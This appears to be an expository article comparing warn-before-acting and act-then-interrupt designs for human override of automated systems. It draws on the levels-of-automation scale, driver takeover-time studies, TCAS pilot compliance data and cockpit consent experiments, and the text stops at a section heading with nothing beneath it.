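# Human override of automated actions: warning before acting compared with acting and allowing interruption

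## What it means to warn before acting or to act and allow interruption

Human override is any input by which a person prevents, stops, suspends or replaces an action that a machine is about to take or is already taking. Cars that brake by themselves, aircraft on autopilot, industrial plants with automatic shutdown and AI agents that run commands on a computer all need a way for people to override them, and two designs are common. In a notify-then-act design, the system announces an action and starts it after a delay unless a person stops it. In an act-then-interrupt design, the system starts without waiting, and a person can stop, suspend or reverse the action afterwards.

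Both designs give the person a formal right to override, but that right is useful only if the person has effective control, meaning they can notice the action, understand it and change it in time to alter the outcome. Much of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from engineers and psychologists who worked on remote-controlled submersibles, then cockpits, and later cars.

### Handing the steering back

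A lane-keeping system detects the painted lines on the road and applies a little force to the steering to keep the car near the middle of its lane. In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, Inagaki (2005) imagines a car with such a system, whose computer also monitors how much force the driver applies to the wheel. For some time the driver has applied almost none, perhaps because they are drowsy or relying too much on the system. The computer is programmed to respond by returning the steering to the driver, on the theory that having something to do will restore attention. How should it do this?

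The mildest option is a remark: "You seem to be bored." Nothing happens if the driver disagrees or is too sleepy to take it in. A more explicit option is a question: "Shall I let you drive yourself?" If the driver doesn't answer, the system can only keep steering. A stronger message is "I will hand over control to you in a few seconds." The driver can refuse, but one who is too slow to do so gets control anyway. The system can also switch to standby first and report it afterwards: "I have just handed over control to you." A driver who was not ready may find this upsetting. Finally, the system can switch to standby without any message. When the car later drifts towards the edge of the lane, the driver waits for a correction that the system has always made before but no longer makes.

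The example is slightly perverse because the automatic action is the automation withdrawing, so a driver who overrides it keeps the machine on, whereas most overrides turn a machine off. A driver who has dozed off is also especially unfit to take over the steering when a timer runs out. But the example shows that an unanswered message has no natural meaning, so the designer has to decide whether silence means "carry on steering" or "hand over".

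### The order of events

An automatic action usually follows a sequence. The system detects a condition, such as slack steering or an obstacle ahead, and gives notice. There may then be a veto window, the time between the announcement and the start of the action, when a person can prevent it. The action then starts. At some moment the situation reaches the point of no return, after which neither the person nor the machine can avoid the harm in question. Finally, the action ends.

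A notify-then-act system warns the person before it starts an action, and the person can stop the action in the time between. An act-then-interrupt system notifies the person when the action starts or later, and the person can intervene from the start until the action becomes irreversible. A designer can offer both, with a countdown before the action and a stop button after it starts.

The point of no return depends on the hazard as well as on the machine, so it can come at different points in the sequence. When a lane-keeping system switches to standby, its action is over in an instant, but the danger that the car will drift out of its lane is still to come. In emergency braking, if detection comes late, a collision may be unavoidable before the brakes start to work. This matters most for the silent handover, where the driver keeps the formal power to steer and has plenty of time to use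 it, but gets no sign that it is needed.

### The scale of levels

Engineers usually place such designs on a ten-step scale that goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people and computers could jointly control undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. Each step, called a level of automation, describes how the human and computer divide a decision. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a set of alternatives, and at level 3 it narrows the set to a few. The table gives the levels that matter for warning and interruption, in the wording Thomas Sheridan published in 1992, together with an extra level that Inagaki added.

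| Level | What the computer does, in the words of the scale | Lane-keeping message | When the notice comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | "suggests one" (one course of action) | "You seem to be bored." | The system only advises |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | "Shall I let you drive yourself?" | Before the action, which waits for a yes |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | "I will hand over control to you in a few seconds." | Before the action, which waits for the time to run out |
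| 6.5 | "executes automatically upon telling the human what it is going to do" | None in the original; "I am handing over now" would fit | As the action starts |
| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs humans" | "I have just handed over control to you." | After the action |
| 8 | "informs him after execution only if he asks" | Silence | Only on request |

At level 9, the computer informs the human afterwards if its program calls for it, and at level 10, it acts and ignores the human.

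A level number is unclear without its wording, because published versions of the scale differ and one changed line can turn a chance to refuse into a report after the fact. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article for air traffic controllers and pilots, gives only nine levels. Levels 4 to 8 keep their places, but at level 9 the computer now ignores the human. Car makers advertise levels from a different scale, the six-step one of the engineering society SAE International, so a "Level 3" car has nothing to do with level 3 here.

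At level 6.5, the machine explains an action as it carries it out, without giving the operator a chance to veto it. The level first appeared in a 1997 paper that Inagaki wrote with Makoto Itoh and Neville Moray. They were concerned about automation surprise, in which operators wonder what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Some emergency actions are essential for safety and may leave no time for a veto, but if the machine acts first and explains later, it startles the operator during the emergency.

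Inagaki shows the difference with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set gap to the car in front by braking gently. Suppose the car in front brakes much harder than the system's ordinary braking can match. At level 4, the system sounds an alert telling the driver to brake hard but takes no further action. At level 6, it sounds the alert and applies an emergency brake if the driver does not respond within a set time. At level 6.5, it sounds the alert and applies the emergency brake at the same time. In computer simulations of drivers who had become less vigilant during long stretches of successful automatic driving, level 4 produced significantly more accidents than either of the others. The result depends on how well the simulation models a distracted person, but it makes sense that a design that depends entirely on a prompt human response does badly when the human has stopped watching.

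The label "level 6" seems generous for the middle scheme. The driver can refuse the automatic action in the lane-keeping case, but in the braking case the alert only prompts the driver to brake, which pre-empts the automatic action rather than refusing it. If the driver sees that the alarm is false and does nothing, the car still applies the emergency brake. So a design can include a delay before the action without offering a useful veto.

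### Approval, silence and announcement

Levels 5, 6 and 6.5 are easy to confuse because in all three the person learns of the action no later than when it begins. The differences are clearer with two example drivers, one who is asleep and one who is wide awake but does not want to take over the driving.

If the system requires approval, neither driver is handed the steering, because neither has said yes. If it counts silence as permission, the sleeping driver is handed the steering and the one who objects is not. If it merely announces the change, both are handed the steering, and the one who objects can only switch lane-keeping back on. A veto therefore protects people who are paying attention, and in this example the system sends the message because the driver seems not to be. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) also separates approval from a veto. The human keeps final authority at level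 5 and below and loses it from level 6 upwards, even though level 6 still offers a veto.

### Words for overriding

"Override" covers several inputs with different effects. Vetoing an action means refusing it during the veto window, so that it never starts. Interrupting means stopping an action already under way, either by suspending it, so that it can continue later, or by cancelling it, so that any further attempt needs a new command. Cancelling an action that is still waiting to start has the same effect as vetoing it. Taking over means performing the task in the machine's place. None of these undoes what has already happened. That requires a separate act of reversal, which isn't possible for some actions.

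The most important distinction is between taking over an automated action and cancelling it. Inagaki recounts the crash of an Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya in 1994. During the final approach, the pilot unintentionally commanded a go-around, the manoeuvre in which an aircraft abandons a landing and climbs away. The pilot then decided to land, and knew that the autopilot was in go-around mode, but did not follow the procedure for cancelling it. Instead, the pilot tried to take over by pushing the aircraft down by hand. The autopilot was still set to climb, and its control program treated the push as a disturbance and corrected it with a stronger input the other way. When the aircraft would not descend smoothly, the pilot pushed harder.

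On some other aircraft, a similar push would have been legitimate. Those aircraft have a "supervisory override", which lets the pilot add force to the autopilot's when its manoeuvre is not good enough, while both keep flying the aircraft. The effect of a pilot's force on the controls depends on how the designers chose to interpret it, so the pilot has to know which interpretation applies.

### Consent and exception

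Aviation's terms for the broader choice, management by consent and management by exception, come from Charles Billings's work on cockpit automation. Under management by consent, the automation may act only after a person explicitly approves, while under management by exception it may act on its own unless a person intervenes. Billings was also among the main proponents of human-centred automation, the principle that the human operator must remain the final authority.

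Management by consent corresponds to level 5. Management by exception is much broader and includes both notify-then-act, such as a countdown with a veto, and act-then-interrupt, such as a machine that acts at once and has a stop button. In both forms, the person who objects has to make the effort, whether before or after the action.

Inagaki describes modes of the Aegis naval combat system on both sides of this line. In "automatic special" mode, weapon delivery is automatic, but an operator has to press the fire button. In the fully automated mode, the ship defends itself without the operator, because an attack may leave too little time for a person to complete the steps. Whether this second mode counts as management by exception or plain autonomy depends on whether the operator can interrupt it, which is not clear from the mode's name.

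Consent is the more cautious arrangement on paper, though experiments on consent have found that people also approve plans whose conflicts they have missed.

### What the scale leaves out

The main criticism of the scale is that it has only one dimension. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it led designers to think of every gain in automation as a loss of human control. He would measure the two separately, so that a design can score high on both. One of his examples is a surgical robot, which is heavily automated and lets the surgeon cut more precisely than an unaided hand could. An airbag is also heavily automated but allows no human control, because there is no time for it.

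Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, make a related complaint about the SAE levels for cars. The levels list which tasks the automation performs and leave the rest to the driver, without any check that a person can do them. At SAE Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must supervise continuously and take over immediately when necessary. They compare this to joining a two-person team in which only your teammate has seen the instructions, but you must finish the assignment without notice if the teammate fails, and take all the blame. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports another objection, from a 2018 review by David Kaber of North Carolina State University, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning revive a complaint from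 1985 that methods for dividing work between people and machines presume there are data on human performance specific to the design.

Sheridan had reservations too. Shneiderman quotes him as saying in 2000 that the published level descriptions "have been taken more seriously than were expected", and Canellas and Haga cite a 2018 comment that he never meant the scale as "a prescription for designing automation". In 2000 he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens refined the scale by splitting a machine's work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and proposed choosing a level for each. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system, for example, can then be rated separately at each stage. It detects other traffic and works out the threat with very little human help, but it is at level 4 for action because it only advises the pilot to climb or descend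 and cannot move the aircraft.

These criticisms weaken the scale as a general theory of automation more than they weaken its use here. For one action at one moment, a machine can wait for approval, allow time for a veto, or act without waiting, and levels 5 to 7 put these options in a sensible order. The more serious gap for this purpose is that the scale does not specify whether a person can stop an action once it has begun. A machine with a stop button and one without can both be at level 7.

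The scale also doesn't specify any durations. Level 6 allows "a restricted time", which could be half a second or an hour. In 2014, Sheridan asked how long automation should wait for an overloaded operator to act before it takes control, but he gave no figure.

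## How many seconds a person needs and how many the hazard leaves

An automated system can wait for a person's veto only as long as the hazard allows. Researchers have measured whether people can use that time, far more often with drivers than with pilots.

### The time budget

Suppose a clock starts when a hazard first becomes detectable. Then:

*longest veto window = time to the point of no return − detection delay − time the machine needs to carry out the action*

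The last term runs from the command to the moment the action takes effect. For a car's brakes, this is the fraction of a second it takes braking force to build up. The point of no return already accounts for the distance the car then needs to stop, so subtracting that distance here would count it twice.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 80 metres ahead, with no room to swerve. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, so the brakes must take effect within the first 55 metres, which the car covers in 2.75 seconds. If the system needs 0.5 seconds to detect the obstacle and the brakes need 0.25 seconds to take effect, the driver has at most 2 seconds to veto the braking.

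The person's side of the budget is also a sum:

*person's time = noticing + understanding + deciding + moving*

A veto works only if the total time the person needs is shorter than the time available. If the person has to take over from the machine, as when a driver must brake, that action also needs time to take effect before harm becomes unavoidable.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) splits a driver's response into similar stages, but separates returning the hands and feet to the wheel and pedals from the steering or braking that follows. It cites an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the driving position, which a better alarm sound would not speed up, than to perceive and process the request to drive.

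Pressing a cancel button is a smaller movement than taking the wheel, but the person has to decide that the machine is wrong. Almost all the measurements come from people complying with a warning, so they are only a rough guide to how long a veto takes.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose, purely for illustration, that response times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most responses then bunch together at the fast end and a few trail off into a long, slow tail. Let the median be 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms 0.5. The share of people who have responded by time *t* is

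$$P(T \le t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/2.5)}{0.5}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That comes to about 33% within 2 seconds, 92% within 5 seconds and 99.7% within 10 seconds.

The mean of this distribution is about 2.8 seconds, and a veto window of that length would be too short for 40% of people. Lengthening the window from 5 seconds to 10 cuts the share who miss it from about 1 in 12 to about 1 in 360.

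If the mean stays at 2.8 seconds but the standard deviation of the logarithms rises to 0.8, more people respond very quickly, with 49% now responding within 2 seconds. The share who need more than 10 seconds also rises, from 0.3% to 2.4%. The mean does not show either change, and the increase in slow responses matters much more if the machine is about to do something dangerous.

Real response times skew towards the slow end, though the exact lognormal shape is an assumption here. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fits the averages of different studies better than a normal one, but this doesn't show that it fits the response times of individual people. They also found that the mean and standard deviation rise together (a correlation of 0.82 across 397 experimental conditions), so a slow average usually comes with a wide spread. But they point out that outliers determine the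 risk of a collision, and give the example of a driver asleep at the wheel. A curve fitted to people who are awake won't predict how long that driver takes to respond.

Some published average response times are also too low because they leave out participants who never reacted and so had no response time to include.

### What a mistaken action does in the same seconds

In an act-then-interrupt design, the person doesn't have to respond before a countdown ends, but the action continues while they respond. If a car brakes by mistake at 6 m/s² and the driver cancels the braking after 1.5 seconds, the car has already slowed by 6 × 1.5 = 9 m/s, or 32 km/h.

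Cancelling the braking does not restore the lost speed. Suppose this car and the one behind it were both travelling at 100 km/h, one second apart, or about 28 metres. When the braking stops, the car behind has closed the gap by about 7 metres and is still gaining at 9 m/s. If neither driver changes speed, the cars collide a little over two seconds later.

In the first illustrative distribution above, only about 15% of drivers would respond within 1.5 seconds. The median driver, at 2.5 seconds, would lose 15 m/s (54 km/h) of speed before responding, and about 11% would not have responded by the time a car that started at 100 km/h had stopped. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman classes unexpected braking that is too fast for an ordinary driver to respond to as a design defect, and argues that drivers should not be blamed for failing to correct it.

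A person who misses a veto window by half a second prevents nothing, while one who interrupts the braking half a second late lets the car lose another 3 m/s, which may or may not matter depending on the traffic behind. Being able to interrupt therefore still helps a slow responder, but the car loses some speed before even a fast responder can stop the braking.

### Pilots and plant operators

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners is advice-only. It issues instructions to climb, descend or level off, called "resolution advisories". Inagaki puts the advisory at 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach and the expected response time at 5 seconds.

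Those 5 seconds cover only the delay before the pilot starts to manoeuvre. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) describes the standard model, in which the pilot then accelerates the aircraft up or down at a quarter of gravitational acceleration. From level flight, it takes another 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet a minute, so even a pilot who responds exactly as the model assumes needs 8.1 seconds.

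The delay matters at the short end of the range. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 15 seconds from their closest approach, and only one manoeuvres. By a simple calculation, a pilot who starts after 5 seconds opens a vertical gap of about 210 feet, but one who starts after 10 seconds opens only about 85 feet, which is inside the 100-foot vertical limit that analysts use to define a near mid-air collision.

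Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used 12 months of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe to check what pilots do. They counted an advisory as followed if the aircraft had reached the vertical speed it called for. The table shows the results for the first advisory in each encounter. Each column covers only advisories that lasted at least the time shown.

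| Advisory | Followed at 8 s | Followed at 12 s | Followed at 16 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% of 148 | 21% of 91 | 14% of 42 |
| Descend | 25% of 122 | 31% of 88 | 23% of 39 |
| Level off | 43% of 759 | 63% of 695 | 64% of 624 |
| All assessed | 38% | 55% | 58% |

The 8-second test is strict, since a pilot who responds exactly by the book just fails it, and the radar data refresh only every 4 seconds, which makes the timing imprecise. Both problems matter much less by 12 seconds. Compliance with level-off advisories improves a lot by then, but compliance with climb and descend advisories barely changes. Selection may explain part of this, because an advisory that the pilot obeys promptly can end sooner and so drop out of the later columns. Still, slow reactions seem unlikely to be the whole problem.

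American data point the same way. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, analysed 80,955 encounters that began with a climb or descend advisory, mostly near large airports. Their test of compliance was much easier to pass, since the aircraft only had to reach 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, but only 56% of pilots complied. Compliance fell to 29% when the advisory opposed the aircraft's current motion, for example by telling a descending pilot to climb, and to 7% when this happened during an approach to parallel runways.

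Some of these pilots surely had good reasons. US crews may disregard an advisory if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, or if they believe complying would endanger the flight. Still, a typical delay with some spread around it is a poor model of what pilots do. A designer also needs to know how many people will not respond at all, and when.

Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters under different assumptions about how likely pilots were to respond to a climb or descend advisory. In one version, every pilot had the same 66% chance of responding. In another, the chance varied with the details of the encounter, around the same average. The estimated collision risk was higher in the second version because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where responding would have helped most.

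For terrain warnings in aircraft, Inagaki gives 40 to 60 seconds for the first caution and 20 to 30 seconds for the more urgent warning that follows. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact.

Under a common convention, the 30-minute rule, designers of nuclear plants assume in their safety analysis that operators give no help in the first half hour after an accident begins, so the automatic systems have to manage alone until then. The figure varies between countries. It is an allowance rather than a measurement, and operators can act sooner. By contrast, TCAS depends on a trained pilot responding correctly within seconds, because the aircraft could collide long before half an hour had passed.

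### Drivers

Zhang and colleagues gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, covering 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a takeover request, or a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The slowest drivers were in an experiment that gave them a 60-second countdown, and they took about 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. Presumably they could have been much quicker but had no need to hurry. In urgent situations, where drivers had 8 seconds or less before a collision or were told to react as quickly as possible, the average was 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds when urgency was low.

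Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a difference between drivers' ability to take over and their motivation to do so. With time to spare, drivers check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before touching the controls. The 2.72-second figure therefore partly reflects how much time the experimenters gave drivers, and is not a measure of how much they need.

The next table gives average differences between pairs of conditions within the same studies, because comparisons within a study isolate causes better than comparisons between studies.

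| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Longer time budget, compared with a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and doing nothing else | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with the hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound, compared with a visual request only | −1.41 s |

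The rows on closed eyes and on sound are each based on five or fewer studies. The delay from holding something is also less certain than it looks. In a statistical model that controls for the other conditions, it is about 0.6 seconds, which raises a typical urgent takeover time from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds. By either estimate, holding something slows drivers more than looking at something does.

The drop of a full second on the second attempt is a reason to use these averages cautiously. In most of the experiments each participant went through several conditions, so many of the responses came from people who had just practiced, whereas an ordinary driver may go months between urgent takeovers. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where nobody can get hurt, and only five took place in real cars.

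A second meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, covers 51 studies and also finds that longer time budgets go with longer takeover times, by about 1.8% per extra second. But it links urgent requests to takeover times about 37% longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency shortens them. The two analyses may be measuring different things, since an urgent-sounding request differs from an urgent situation. Zhang and colleagues have the stronger case on urgency because three different methods found an effect in the same direction. They also found that traffic slows drivers, while the second meta-analysis found that it speeds them up.

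A fast takeover is not necessarily a good one. In the 51-study analysis, shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, more wandering within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. This doesn't show that responding quickly causes crashes, since drivers respond fastest in the most dangerous situations. But takeover time is usually measured up to the driver's first meaningful use of the controls, often turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way, so it doesn't measure whether the driver understands what is going on.

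Understanding a situation may take a driver far longer than taking the wheel. Koopman writes that people who have mentally tuned out while supervising a car can easily need tens of seconds to regain awareness, while a safe drive can turn fatal in perhaps five or ten. His estimate of tens of seconds is an expert's judgement rather than an experimental result, but it is compatible with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, because a driver can grab the wheel long before working out where the danger is.

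Drivers who come to depend on a warning can also fail to notice a hazard without it. In an experiment that Inagaki describes, 20 students drove with adaptive cruise control, and an alert sounded when the car ahead braked too hard for the system to handle and they had to brake themselves. The alert worked on seven trials in a row and then failed to sound on the next. The students braked significantly later on that trial than on the trials when the alert worked.

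Reviews before Zhang and colleagues had suggested how long a car should give its driver to take over. One judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate. Zhang and colleagues declined to suggest a number because, they argued, averages cannot support one. That seems right, since 10 seconds is enough for 99.7% of people in the first illustrative distribution but still leaves roughly 1 takeover in 360 too late, and a large fleet of cars might produce many takeovers.

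### The price of an earlier warning

Warning people earlier gives them more time to respond, but the warning then depends on a longer-range prediction, which is less accurate. A small error in estimated speed produces a larger error in predicted position with every second of extrapolation. People and vehicles also have more time to change course, so more of the predicted threats would have gone away on their own.

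An example with made-up numbers shows how warning earlier produces more false alarms. Suppose two aircraft will pass 500 feet apart vertically, which is safe, and a warning system raises an alarm whenever it predicts a gap of less than 200 feet. Its estimate of how fast the vertical gap is changing has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 500 feet a minute. At 15 seconds before the closest approach, the resulting error in the predicted gap has a standard deviation of 125 feet, and the system raises a false alarm about 0.8% of the time. At 35 seconds, with the same sensors and threshold, the standard deviation is about 290 feet and the false-alarm rate is 14%.

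The designer could require stronger evidence before the early alarm, but the system would then miss more real conflicts or detect them later, losing the time the early warning was meant to gain.

TCAS can issue an advisory when the pilot was about to avoid the conflict anyway. About 65% of the advisories that Michalski and Drozdowski examined told the pilot to level off. They write that this typically happens when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards the height air traffic control has assigned it, and another aircraft is flying at the next level. A straight-line projection of the first aircraft's path passes through the second's height, even though the pilot may be about to level off. Londner and Moss cite an earlier analysis of US radar data in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft already had a safe vertical separation of 500 feet. Some of those advisories may still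 have been warranted, since aircraft that are safely separated at one moment may not be twenty seconds later, but crews might understandably regard many of them as nuisances.

TCAS sets its warning time partly by altitude. It warns earlier and protects a larger volume of airspace at higher altitudes, and warns later nearer the ground. Below about 1,000 feet, it stops issuing resolution advisories.

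Nuisance activations can also use up the time that an earlier warning gains. Inagaki imagines a driver on a dark night whose car warns of an obstacle ahead. The driver looks, sees nothing, and spends time deciding whether it is a false alarm. A driver who has already had ten false alarms may take longer to decide or ignore the warning. The pilot data are consistent with this. Londner and Moss note that TCAS tends to alert unnecessarily when aircraft approach parallel runways, and pilots complied with 45% of advisories there, compared with 62% elsewhere. But those pilots can often see the other aircraft, and a climb would usually mean abandoning the landing, so distrust of the system is only one possible reason for the lower compliance.

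A common compromise is to give an undemanding signal early and a demanding one later. Terrain warning systems issue a caution and then a warning, and TCAS usually announces nearby traffic before it instructs the pilot to manoeuvre. More false alarms are tolerable in the early signal because it requires only attention, and a pilot who is already looking needs less time to notice the hazard when the second signal comes. Automatic emergency braking and automatic ground-collision avoidance also delay the action itself until almost the last moment.

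The other way to gain time is to improve the prediction. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and cars that transmit information to each other. If a stopped vehicle around a bend transmits its position, an approaching car doesn't have to infer that it is there, so it can warn its driver earlier without raising more false alarms.

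## What a person can judge before an action starts

A veto window of any length is useless to someone who cannot tell that the action is wrong. Airline pilots are good subjects for testing this because they routinely approve actions that an automatic system proposes, and an experimenter can include a bad proposal among the good ones.

The human-factors researchers Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, where automation needs the pilot's approval before it acts; management by exception, where it acts without approval but the pilot can override it; and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them, by their own account, and substantial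 numbers found overriding it too easy, too difficult or both.

The 78.2% figure is a poor measure of how often surprises happen, because a pilot who has had one in twenty years counts the same as a pilot who has one every month. The shift in preference away from consent is sensible for less critical tasks, since few people want to approve every trivial step. It is harder to defend under time pressure, unless a rushed approval is worth little, as experiments suggest is often the case.

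### Approving a wrong descent

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to air traffic control clearances (instructions on route, height and speed). The pilots could disallow the automation's proposed actions. Each descent contained a different planted conflict.

Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is the problem. For example, a controller might tell the pilot to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the clearance in an undesirable way.

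The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the wrong actions go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter concluded from the pilots' performance and what they said as they worked that poor feedback and difficulty predicting what the system would do next contributed to these failures.

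Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation doing too much. When a pilot enters a new landing runway in a 757's flight management computer, the computer also deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the descent. The designers chose this because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, which needs a new descent path. But if air traffic control only moves the aircraft to a parallel runway, the controller still expects it to meet the old restrictions. Pilots often don't notice that the restrictions are gone.

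An extra action is harder to catch than a missing one because pilots tend to check the few instruments that should confirm what they expect, rather than scanning them all. A pilot who has asked for 10,000 feet looks at the altitude setting and will probably notice if it is wrong or hasn't changed. But nothing prompts a pilot who has asked for a different runway to look at the altitude restrictions. If the runway change also deletes those restrictions, the pilot has approved the new runway but has not knowingly approved the deletion.

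Experience and trust also mattered. Olson reports that pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automation. He suggests that they had forgotten parts of their initial training and had not yet seen enough to make up for it. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation. The first link makes sense, but the second is odd, because a distrustful pilot ought to check more. Perhaps pilots who distrust automation use it less and know less about how it behaves, but that is a guess.

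Olson cites research in which a second pilot caught relatively few errors, because both pilots had a similar understanding of the situation and the automation. For example, two pilots who don't expect the computer to delete anything won't look for deletions.

### How often pilots catch a bad clearance

An earlier experiment by Hahn and Hansman, *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (1992), gives an idea of how often pilots miss such errors. Nine airline pilots flew descents in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and received both acceptable and unacceptable clearances by voice, as text or as a route drawn on the map display.

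Pilots detected 96% of the 83 clearances that would have taken them into a thunderstorm, but only 55% of the 52 that contained a routing error, such as a wrong destination or a waypoint from a different approach. In one scenario, the controller cleared the pilot to land on LaGuardia's runway 31 using a radio beam, but sent the aircraft to a waypoint for the visual approach, well away from the beam.

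These rates probably overstate how well pilots spot bad clearances. Each pilot received about 18 of them during the experiment, which is enough to make anyone suspicious. A pilot on an ordinary flight has much less reason to expect one.

The pilots' different responses to storms and routes probably had less to do with vigilance than with what they could know. A storm on the weather radar is dangerous whatever the controller intended. An odd route might be wrong, or it might keep the aircraft clear of traffic that the crew cannot see. Hahn and Hansman had to drop 28 other clearances from the routing analysis because they had designed them as illogical detours, and busy airports often use detours that seem illogical to space out traffic. One pilot said that crews flying into New York "expect anything". A person in this position has enough information to veto an obvious danger, but not an unexplained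 decision.

In a simulator study by Hahn and Hansman, pilots caught 64% of routing errors when the flight computer loaded the clearance automatically and 42% when they typed it in themselves. The sample was too small to confirm the difference, and the simulator's keypad differed from the one the pilots were used to. Hahn and Hansman suggest that typing used up attention the pilots needed for thinking about the route.

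However, Olson reports that in a 1999 simulator study, automatic loading made pilots less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed instead, they responded late because they were poorly aware of their current altitude, and some tried to diagnose a fault in the autopilot. The two results are compatible if automatic loading gives pilots more time to think about the route but makes them less aware of details such as their altitude, and which effect matters more depends on the error.

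Time pressure makes either kind of checking worse. People in a hurry use less of the available information and tend to stick to one strategy. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 flying to Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected straight-in approach, which left them short of time. When the controller cleared them to a point called Rozo, they entered "R", which the computer matched to a radio beacon roughly 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The aircraft began to turn back while descending among mountains. The crew took almost a minute to realise they were nearly 180 degrees off course, and the aircraft then hit a mountain. A human navigator would probably have asked why they wanted to turn away from the airport, but the computer could not detect that the command was ambiguous.

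### What a notice has to contain

Suppose the flight computer announced a runway change like this:

"The landing runway will change to 27 right in 15 seconds. This will delete the altitude limits at the next three waypoints, because a new runway usually needs a new descent. Press CANCEL to keep the current plan."

The example is invented, but it contains the five things a person needs for an informed veto.

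| Content | Wording in the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The action | "Changing landing runway to 27 right" | The machine does something other than what the person meant |
| Its start time | "in 15 seconds" | The person cannot tell whether there is time to check |
| Its side effects | "This will delete the altitude limits" | The person agrees to one change and gets two |
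| Its reason | "because a new runway usually needs a new descent" | The person cannot tell whether an odd action is sensible |
| How to stop it | "Press CANCEL" | The person objects but uses the wrong control |

A notice has to describe the action in terms that the person can compare with what they intended. In 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to program a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode and took the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. A notice that spelled out "descending at 3,300 feet a minute" might have helped the crew, but merely repeating the digits would not have helped much.

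The reason for an action is the easiest part of a warning to leave out, but it can reveal a mistake. If the designers assumed that a runway change requires a new descent, a pilot who is only moving to a parallel runway can see that the assumption doesn't apply. Olson writes that cockpit automation often gives plenty of feedback about what it is doing and little about why. Inagaki argues that people working with automation need to recognise its intention, understand the reason for it, share its picture of the situation and see the limits of what it can do.

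Crews who can't see how much control force the autopilot is using can take over at a bad moment. Olson describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at high altitude. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot used more and more force to keep the wings level, but the displays made this hard to see. When the crew switched the autopilot off, the force they needed to hold level flight surprised them, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they recovered.

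Instructions for stopping an action matter because people can find the normal controls harder to use than the emergency ones. In a study of pilots that Olson cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. A pilot can usually disconnect the autopilot at once, but keeping the new runway while restoring the old altitude limits is much harder during an approach.

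A complete notice also takes time to read. The example has 36 words, so reading it at a normal speed of about four words a second takes 9 of the 15 seconds. That leaves 6 seconds to find the altitude limits, decide whether they still apply and press the button, if the pilot was looking at the screen when the message appeared.

### Whether better displays would fix the problem

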